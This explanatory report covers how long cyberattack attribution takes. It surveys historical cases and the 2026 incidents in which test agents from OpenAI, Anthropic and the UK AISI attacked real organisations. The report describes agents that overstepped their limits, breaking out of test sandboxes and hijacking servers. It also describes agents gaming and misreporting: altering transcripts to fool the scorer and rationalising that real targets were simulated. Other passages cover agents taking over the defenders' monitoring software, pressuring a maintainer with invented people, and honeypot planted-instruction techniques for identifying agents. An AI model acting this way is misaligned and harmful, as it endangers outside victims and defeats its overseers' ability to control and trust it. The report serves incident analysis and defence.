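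| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021: Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 |
| Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021 | 10 May 2021: the DarkSide gang | 3 |
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | 31 October 2026: North Korea | 2 |

In the SolarWinds case, spies hid a back door in updates to widely used network software. Colonial Pipeline shut down a major American fuel pipeline after ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, infected its business computers.

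The two quickest attributions involved attackers whom investigators already knew. DarkSide supplied ransomware to other criminals as a business, so the FBI could name the gang without knowing which individuals had broken in. The FBI tied the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a campaign it had been following for years. In February 2025, it had taken five days to blame the same campaign for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. Investigators would have no such history to draw on if the attacker were an AI agent that nobody had encountered before.

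Prior access also helped investigators attribute the Sony attack. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that American spies had been inside North Korean networks before the attack. The FBI's director said the hackers had sometimes been sloppy about hiding their IP addresses. But the bureau published few technical details at first, and some security researchers thought a disgruntled employee was a more likely culprit than North Korea.

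### Knowing and saying so

Governments may identify an attacker long before they name them publicly. The Washington Post reported on 14 June 2017, 33 days after WannaCry began, that the National Security Agency had linked it to North Korea with moderate confidence. The formal American statement came 188 days after that report, although a British minister had blamed North Korea in a radio interview in October. The Post also reported that by November 2017, months before the public statements about NotPetya, the CIA had concluded with high confidence that Russian military intelligence was behind that attack.

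There are several reasons to wait before publicly accusing an attacker. Publishing evidence can reveal how spies obtained it. Prosecutors need evidence they are prepared to use in court. Even so, Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* reports that the United States issued ten indictments linking foreign states to hacking in 2018 alone. Governments may also want to coordinate with allies or prepare sanctions first. The European Union didn't impose sanctions for WannaCry and NotPetya until July 2020, and a study by the German research institute SWP (2021) found that Europe's attributions relied on intelligence from NATO partners. A victim may also gain little by accusing someone it can't punish. Edwards and Axelrod (2017) model this choice as a game and ask when a victim should tolerate an attack instead.

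Political statements can also make it harder to say when an attack was attributed. The US secretary of state blamed Russia for the SolarWinds attack five days after it became public, but the next day the president suggested that China might be responsible. The intelligence agencies said on 5 January 2021 that the attack was likely Russian in origin, and the formal attribution came more than three months later.

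Someone considering an emergency halt could act on a private assessment, so they might not have to wait as long as the delays in the table. The American guide says analysts can sometimes attribute an attack within hours, though their accuracy and confidence depend on the available data.

### Delays across thousands of incidents

Six famous cases can't show how long attribution normally takes. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from EuRepoC, a European research consortium, covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC measures the time from the start of an operation to its public attribution. By that definition, attributing the SolarWinds attack took at least 19 months, because the intruders were in the company's network by September 2019.

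EuRepoC finds that official and legal attributions take longer than unofficial ones and attackers' own claims of responsibility. The average delay has fallen over the years. Part of that fall could be an illusion, because an operation that began in 2024 can't yet have taken five years to attribute. The consortium acknowledges that very old operations still awaiting attribution can change its averages.

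The data come from public sources, so they omit attributions that governments keep secret. EuRepoC's *Codebook* (2023) excludes failed attacks unless the attackers got into the network at some point. In March 2023, the consortium began including all attacks on critical infrastructure, even those with no political connection. According to EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2024), this was the main reason for a striking rise in recorded operations that spring. Figures from before and after the change therefore don't count the same kinds of attacks.

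### The false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, as the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics began in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program took down the organisers' computers. The Wi-Fi, the official app and the website stopped working properly, and staff spent the night rebuilding the systems. Researchers named the program Olympic Destroyer.

Olympic Destroyer contained clues pointing to three countries. The part that erased data overwrote only the beginning of large files, as a program from the North Korean group Lazarus had done, and one of its file names resembled names that Lazarus had used. The security company Intezer found fragments of code it had seen before in malware from Chinese groups. Olympic Destroyer also stole passwords and moved between computers in a similar way to NotPetya, which pointed to Russia.

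Kaspersky reported on 8 March, 27 days after the attack, that somebody had copied the best apparent evidence against North Korea from a Lazarus file. This evidence was the program's Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file to record which versions of the tools produced it. The header matched one from Lazarus malware exactly and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection. Kaspersky's researchers discovered the copying when they compared the header with the rest of the program. The header recorded tools from the late 1990s, but the program had clearly been built with much newer ones.

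A forged North Korean clue was strong evidence that someone wanted to frame North Korea, but it didn't identify the forger. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, looked at the attackers' infrastructure instead. He started with an infected document connected to the Olympic attack and found similar ones aimed at Ukrainian targets. He traced the servers behind them to a web address that the FBI had linked to the 2016 hacking of American state election systems, which the United States blamed on Russian military intelligence. Russia also had a clearer motive. Olympic officials had banned its team from competing under the national flag because of doping, while North Korea was sending athletes and the leader's sister to the Games.

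The Washington Post reported on 24 February, 15 days after the attack, that American officials believed Russia was responsible. The United States and Britain formally blamed Russian military intelligence on 19 October 2020, 983 days after the attack. Investigators had exposed the disguise because one part of the file contradicted another. If the attackers had also built the program with the old tools, investigators would have found no contradiction, and the case against Russia would have depended more on the servers.

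### Habits when an AI does the work

Attackers may not need the skills of an intelligence service to imitate somebody else. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model published profiles of five Russian, Chinese and North Korean hacking groups. The model imitated each group in two simulated intrusions on each of two networks, 20 in total, while another AI defended the network. It gained significant access in all ten attempts on the easier network. Between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques it used there, depending on the group, appeared in the imitated group's official catalogue entry.

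That overlap doesn't show that the imitations would fool an experienced analyst, because the entries list dozens of techniques, including many that other intruders use. Unlike several of the real groups, none of the imitations used custom-built malware or tried to defeat later forensic work. Some of the researchers also work for companies that sell AI security products or training.

The imitations also resembled one another, which is more worrying for investigators. Every attack began with the same techniques, whichever group the model was imitating. In eight of the ten attacks on the easier network, the model took over the defenders' monitoring software, though none of the profiles had suggested it. Unrelated people using the same model may therefore appear to share habits, and the American guide's most important indicator would lead investigators to the model rather than its operator.

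The operator's working hours remain useful evidence when a person has to approve each stage, as in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported. Even without approvals, those hours may affect when new tasks begin. Language is less useful because a model can write fluently in many languages. Slang in its output would be poor evidence of where the operator grew up, though the operator's own prompts could be revealing if investigators obtained them.

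Attackers still make mistakes that reveal which tools they used. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which investigators identified the attacker's model and agent software from session logs and configuration files the attacker had accidentally left exposed.

Typing corrections do not reliably distinguish a person from an AI agent, because some agents delete text too. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared people with AI agents that operate web browsers. Two of the agents pressed delete, which made up an average of 7 percent of keystrokes for one and 2 percent for the other, and the human participants corrected text at similar rates. Other features of typing did distinguish people from agents, but many intruders send whole commands through a program, which leaves the victim no keystrokes to examine.

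### Experiments on recognising agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders set up to study attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that included instructions for AI models in the text intruders would see. An intruder that followed them seemed likely to be a language model, because a simple script wouldn't understand them. A person could follow them too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. In their tests, AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

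In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and Reworr and Volkov found eight possible AI agents. One of the intruders who followed the instructions often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. The true number of agents is unknown, so an error rate can't be calculated from the study. False alarms would also have been a serious problem because agents were so rare. A test that wrongly flagged one interaction in 100,000 would have produced about 81 false alarms, compared with the eight possible agents found. AI-run attacks have become more common since then, which makes a positive result more believable.

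Newer models are harder to catch this way. Pasquini and colleagues tried planted instructions in 30 simulated attacks and never got an agent to give its real name. The agents recognised the trick, and many concluded they were in a trap. Decoy services that seemed to require a model's name, or a written explanation, before releasing passwords worked better. In tests with 15 models, several kinds of agent software and seven types of task, the researchers identified the correct model in 90 to 92 percent of attacks on two of these decoys, compared with about half when they used writing style alone.

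An agent's own statements could easily mislead an investigator. The 15 models gave a name 16,925 times, and 7,854 of those names belonged to another model or were placeholders. Thirteen of the models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. Nobody had told them to lie, so the misdirection was unintentional. An investigator who believed the name might ask the wrong provider to suspend its model while the attack continued.

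The researchers then told six models to give a false name, and the accuracy of their combined method fell from 95 percent to 8 percent. Writing style still identified the model 77 percent of the time on this decoy, compared with 81 percent without the instruction. A real investigator might do worse, because the researchers had earlier samples of every model's writing on the same decoy.

Every attacker in these experiments was an AI, so the figures don't measure how well investigators can tell AI-run intrusions from human-run ones. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) has the same limitation, because it identifies browser agents, mainly by their timing, but assumes that someone has already ruled out a human visitor. Adding delays made its method less accurate until the researchers retrained it. Measuring how often investigators mistake one kind of attacker for another would require a mix of intrusions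 known to be human, scripted or AI-run, including some where a person directed the AI.

### What speed can show

Speed can rule out a person typing each command, but it's weak evidence that an AI was involved. Most ordinary scripted attackers in Reworr and Volkov's honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds, and the Slammer worm spread worldwide in minutes without AI.

An AI agent's speed doesn't show whether anyone told it to attack. An operator may have given the order hours earlier on another computer, and the agent would then work just as fast as one that had chosen the attack itself. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance of a person typing by hand at 50 percent, an agent under human direction at 40 percent and an undirected agent at 10 percent. Commands arriving several times a second rule out a person typing by hand. The other two chances rise to 80 and 20 percent, so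 a directed agent is still four times as likely as an undirected one.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how outsiders might detect an AI escaping control. It notes that an agent could acquire resources in hours, whereas human campaigns take weeks or months. It found no established method for distinguishing a misaligned AI from a compromise by a human attacker or from normal operation.

Pauses may be more informative than bursts of activity. In the espionage campaign, people spent minutes reviewing the results before Claude moved on. A series of similar pauses before major decisions would suggest human supervision, but one pause wouldn't be enough, since an agent may also stop because a service is slow. Investigators can also look for someone benefiting from the attack, by spending stolen money, demanding a ransom or acting on stolen information. Finding nobody doing so is weaker evidence,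 because a spy may wait.

The victim's records usually aren't enough to identify who instructed an AI agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim can see the agent's actions but not the account behind it, while the model provider can see the account but not what the agent does outside the provider's systems. The paper proposes placing a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asking the provider to search its logs for that phrase. This could lead investigators to the operator's account and the instructions the agent received, but it wouldn't work for a model running on the operator's own machines.

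## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its machines but not who was running it. OpenAI had the records of its own agents but didn't know they had attacked another company. A week after Hugging Face shut the agents out, the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

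### Warnings inside OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They include 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but they could all fetch software from one internal package server. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes on that server and using it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May.

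On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons, but strange behaviour is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to hack. Responders had correctly identified the source, which may have reassured them.

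A week later, on 4 July, the agents' heavy use overloaded the package server and caused an outage. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and restricted what agents could do on it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped the importance of the messages between agents. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC.

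| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a hacking test and let it continue | |
| 4–5 July | Agents knock out the package server; responders find a break-in | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, unnoticed by OpenAI | Agents take data and passwords until the company shuts them out |
| 16 July | | The company announces an intrusion by an AI agent system |
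| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials and gets in touch | The company recognises the credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

### How Hugging Face recognised an AI

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Later that day they ran their first commands on one of its machines, and less than 13 hours after that they had administrator access on several groups of machines. Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, and that system connected several warning signs and flagged the break-in.

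Hugging Face's notice of 16 July called the attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived sandboxes, and its command system kept moving between public web services. Ordinary scripts could do both. The software behind the attack also appeared to be built on a framework for AI-driven security research, which was a better clue. Hugging Face didn't base its conclusion on speed alone, because it also had a log of the attacker's actions.

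Without seeing the agents' instructions, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether anybody had ordered the attack. In its notice, it said the model might be a commercial one tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight one without restrictions. Either would have suggested that a person wanted the attack. In fact, a developer was testing its own models with reduced safeguards, a possibility Hugging Face hadn't mentioned. Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement, as it would have done with a human attacker.

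Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the order of the 17,000 events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need one. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models for security work.

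### What made the match

OpenAI's inquiry on 17 July was a routine question from a customer worried about its data. Some OpenAI staff knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal server two weeks earlier, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by what looked like security-research agents. With hindsight, these two events were a good reason to check OpenAI's own tests, but nobody seems to have connected them.

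The alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so it found the evidence while investigating something else. Responders discovered that agents had been storing files at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, in the account of a user whose password had leaked. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

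Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. This match alone didn't prove that the two incidents were the same, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could also have found them. But Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account, and it was very unlikely that all three matched by coincidence.

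Hugging Face couldn't have identified the operator from any of this evidence by itself. The credentials identified the people they had been stolen from. The Organization 1 account and a server the agents had hijacked on the cloud service Modal, where they staged much of the attack, each led to another victim. The hostname is the hardest to dismiss because it belonged to OpenAI. It could have given Hugging Face a reason to call OpenAI, but attackers often work through hijacked servers, and the agents had hijacked this one. An investigator who followed the hostname could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was another victim.

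Searching customer accounts would probably have failed too, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never offered to customers, and the agents were running on its research systems. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so only OpenAI could connect the attack to particular agents and their instructions. A scheme for tracing agents to their owners would have helped only if it covered agents still being tested.

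### The three clocks

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Probably about 2 days | About 8 days |
| Time to contain | Probably less than a day | 5½ hours to start stopping the test; 10 days to stop the last known copy of the research model |
| Time to attribute: an AI did it | At most about 3 days | Within about a day |
| Time to attribute: model and operator | About 7 days | About a day |
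| Time to attribute: intent | About 8 days for OpenAI's account; 44 for an outside one | 2 days for its own account; 38 for an outside one |

Both detection times start from the first theft of data on 11 July. Hugging Face said only, in a notice published on a Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the table uses Monday 13 July, the day the company cut off access, as the assumed detection date. For OpenAI, the alert on 19 July ends the time to detect and starts the time to contain. If the time to contain started with the alert of 27 June instead, it would be at least 22 days, and most of that delay would have come after responders had identified the source.

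OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

### The order in which OpenAI stopped its systems

Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, before they knew that the agents had attacked another company. Early on 20 July they deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. Later that day, after the match, OpenAI blocked any further runs of the test and cut the research systems' access to the internet and the package server.

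OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family, and they locked its files. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Even with full control of its own computers, the company needed ten days to find everything it wanted to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had also taken part, stayed available to customers. Their version had the safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test.

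OpenAI has now told responders to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm, so they don't have to identify the cause first. This rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the staff knew the cause and still saw no need to stop. OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation, which addresses that mistake more directly. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

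### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The prototype ran roughly 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. To Hugging Face, the attack had looked like the work of a single intruder, and nothing in its notice suggested that so many agents were involved.

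The transcripts gave the investigators much better evidence of intent than Hugging Face had. OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw in its target program, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided to carry on because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a person, but none did. The intrusion was therefore autonomous AI action, and the operator could be contacted once someone had identified it.

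Agents also gave each other assignments. An investigator with only one transcript might see an agent obey an order to attack Hugging Face, and could easily assume a person had written it. Finding out that another agent had written it required the message board and the other transcripts.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models broke in to obtain solutions to the test, but METR later found that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the hidden data that counted as an answer, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

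The evidence for this motive is an AI classifier's labels for the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifier judged that about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's report still describes an attempt to steal solutions. The disagreement doesn't affect who was responsible, because on either account the agents wanted a better score, nobody had asked them to attack, and no person profited from the theft.

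METR also found that agents had altered at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent. They had learned to make a transcript show a false result or a command other than the one that had run. The alterations METR found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not human investigators. More skilful alterations would be harder to find, and METR knew of at least one case that its search had missed. Investigators of future incidents will need to compare transcripts with records that the agents couldn't reach.

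METR's method has a related weakness. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI had to switch off its safety filters for the investigators because the filters interfered with the work, much as they had at Hugging Face. The AI produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

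The investigators received more transcripts as they asked for them, and a report based on their first visit alone would have missed most of the activity. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. On their second visit, they picked 15 messages about the attack and could find the author of only three in the transcripts they had. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, when the investigators discovered that some alterations had succeeded. They also traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

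OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR received about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment. It says it stands by its conclusions, but that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. The earlier alerts and OpenAI's handling of them were largely outside METR's remit, so the account of the missed warnings relies mainly on what OpenAI has said. OpenAI had little reason to invent those warnings, but it could have left others out.

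At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was. So the attack had lost much of its force more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

### Corrections to the first accounts

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. The extract skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. The original notice had mentioned only a weekend. According to Elastic, a security software company, the new timeline also clarified how the agents first got in.

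Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that more than a quarter of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face. Hugging Face could describe those days because it had recovered the agents' logs from a sandbox elsewhere. A victim without such logs would have seen only the later part of the campaign.

In August, the security news site Breached.company corrected its early coverage, which had described the intrusion as the work of one agent over one weekend. The reports by OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and the package server's maker are not fully independent, although the site calls them four independent accounts. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report, and METR took some technical details from both companies.

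Press accounts also differ slightly on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the customer inquiry under 16 July, while OpenAI's final report puts it on 17 July, but this doesn't change the clocks. The claim in OpenAI's first announcement that its security team discovered the activity internally is more misleading. It is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and told the public about it.

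### Was it really a runaway AI?

Some commentators found the incident less remarkable than it sounded, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and set them hacking tasks. Dubach wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and wanted to separate what the models did from what the system around them allowed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods weren't.

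The later reports support part of this. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for customers. OpenAI sells those products, so it has an interest in that result, but the missing safeguards clearly mattered. The incident still wasn't human-directed AI use, because OpenAI asked the agents to attack programs set up for the test, and the agents chose Hugging Face themselves. The cooperation among hundreds of agents was also new, and early commentators couldn't have known about it.

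In the title of a commentary, Martin Alderson raised the possibility that the disclosure was "a very bad marketing stunt". Willison (2026) linked to the commentary in *The first known runaway AI agent*, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and was puzzled that OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agents were doing. OpenAI's announcement did advertise its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the occasion to argue for wider access to AI.

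The companies' interest in publicity is a poor explanation for the incident itself, though it may explain how they described it. Hugging Face had announced the break-in and replaced stolen credentials before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI's August report also answers Willison's puzzle with an admission that makes the company look bad. Staff had noticed the agents misbehaving in May, June and early July, and had let the testing continue.

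## Other incidents in which AI was the cause or was blamed

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking its test records and found that its models had also attacked real organisations. By the end of July, agents had also targeted strangers on the internet during a test at a British government institute. Alibaba and Amazon had each dealt with an earlier incident involving one of its own agents. In all these cases the organisation running the agent had records of what the agent had done, so most of the argument has been about what counts as the cause.

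### Four break-ins that nobody had noticed

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found suspicious transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

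The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of code for the Python language. PyPI's automatic checks removed it in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, went looking for it and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

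The first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, the evaluator that also studied the Hugging Face attack. They included a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a mistake in the test software kept it running.

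Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about cases that resemble the known ones, but it is weaker evidence about cases where an agent's reasoning makes an attack look legitimate, because the reviewer was also an AI and might accept that reasoning.

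The January case took about seven months to find, although Anthropic had the transcript all along. No victim had complained, and until OpenAI's announcement Anthropic had no particular reason to look.

### How the verdict changed

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was simulated, and Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Consistent with this view, Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that the models hadn't "escaped" from the test, because a misunderstanding had left the test connected to the internet.

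On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one, but did not settle whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. Anthropic published its full assessment on 9 September, 41 days after the first verdict. It concluded that Claude had shown what it calls biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to risk harm to finish a task). It also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

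Anthropic already had the most important transcript in July. It had quoted a passage in which Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", shortly before the model decided that the internet was fake. Much of the new evidence came from resampling the transcripts. Researchers take a transcript up to a chosen step and change some of the evidence the model sees. They then let the model continue from there many times and count how often it still takes the harmful action.

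If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its surroundings were simulated, signs that they were real should have made it attack less. Researchers tested this by replaying the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software. In about 11 percent of unaltered replays, it wrote that the target might be real. Stronger signs raised that to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the test in about 45 percent of replays. Only an outright statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route. Even then, in 22 percent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

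Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It wrote that the company's website was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise. Adding a record of the company's registration only reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the site from 69 to 67 percent. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read the site. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

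The research model had stopped on its own, and in July Anthropic cited this as a sign that more advanced models might behave better. Later results undermined that conclusion. When researchers replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. The original outcome was unusual, which nobody could have known from reading the one transcript.

These replays are imperfect reconstructions. Another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses in the longer ones, and AI graders did most of the counting. A replay also starts after the model has already taken many actions, which can make it more likely to continue. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, it stopped immediately 90 percent of the time, but only 40 percent if three more steps had followed the reminder. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions of a transcript more than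 any single percentage.

The operational failure was still a cause. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed, and even after the September assessment, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still called them a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Anthropic also found an earlier cause in its own training. For the final version of Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

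The incidents count as autonomous AI action under all of these explanations, because nobody had asked Claude to attack the real organisations. The remedy, however, depends on which explanation is right. Sealing the tests is enough if the open connection fully explains the incidents, but if the model is partly to blame, anyone else running Mythos 5 without safeguards has reason to worry.

So far, this is Anthropic's account of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, for eight weeks at first, with wide access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR staff published in October, was based only on an internal company report on risk, so it isn't an independent check on these cases.

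### An hour at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a test where it had been deliberately given internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had seven models make a total of 122 attempts at simulated hacking challenges. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and let the agents use the internet to download tools.

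On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped all related tests, isolated the machines and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. Every run had ended within an hour of the alert.

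The later review found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst run, the agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI could move this fast because it was the operator. It knew which test was running on the machine that raised the alert, and it had the transcript, so it didn't need the model provider's help. It could also stop everything on its own authority, and a false alarm would have done little more than interrupt some tests. The people on GitHub could see only accounts that appeared to belong to programmers. During the run, one of them warned publicly that the code contained malware, which was enough reason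 to reject the code but didn't help identify who was behind it. GitHub could have closed the accounts, but the agent could have opened new ones, and Tor would have made it hard to trace the connection back to AISI.

An operator doesn't always use these advantages. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test on 27 June and let the test continue. AISI was also slow in one respect, because the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July and nobody was watching the test as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, so an agent that hadn't used Tor might have continued for longer.

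Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing filters. AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. But agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. This and the Anthropic incidents make it hard to blame only Irregular's environments. Out-Law, a legal news service, also reports the suspicion of a publicity stunt, which is less plausible here because AISI sells no models and had to explain why it had been attacking members of the public.

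AISI could not say when the agent understood that its targets were real, and called the evidence mixed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These findings are good evidence of what the model tends to do, but they don't establish what the agent believed was real on 28 July.

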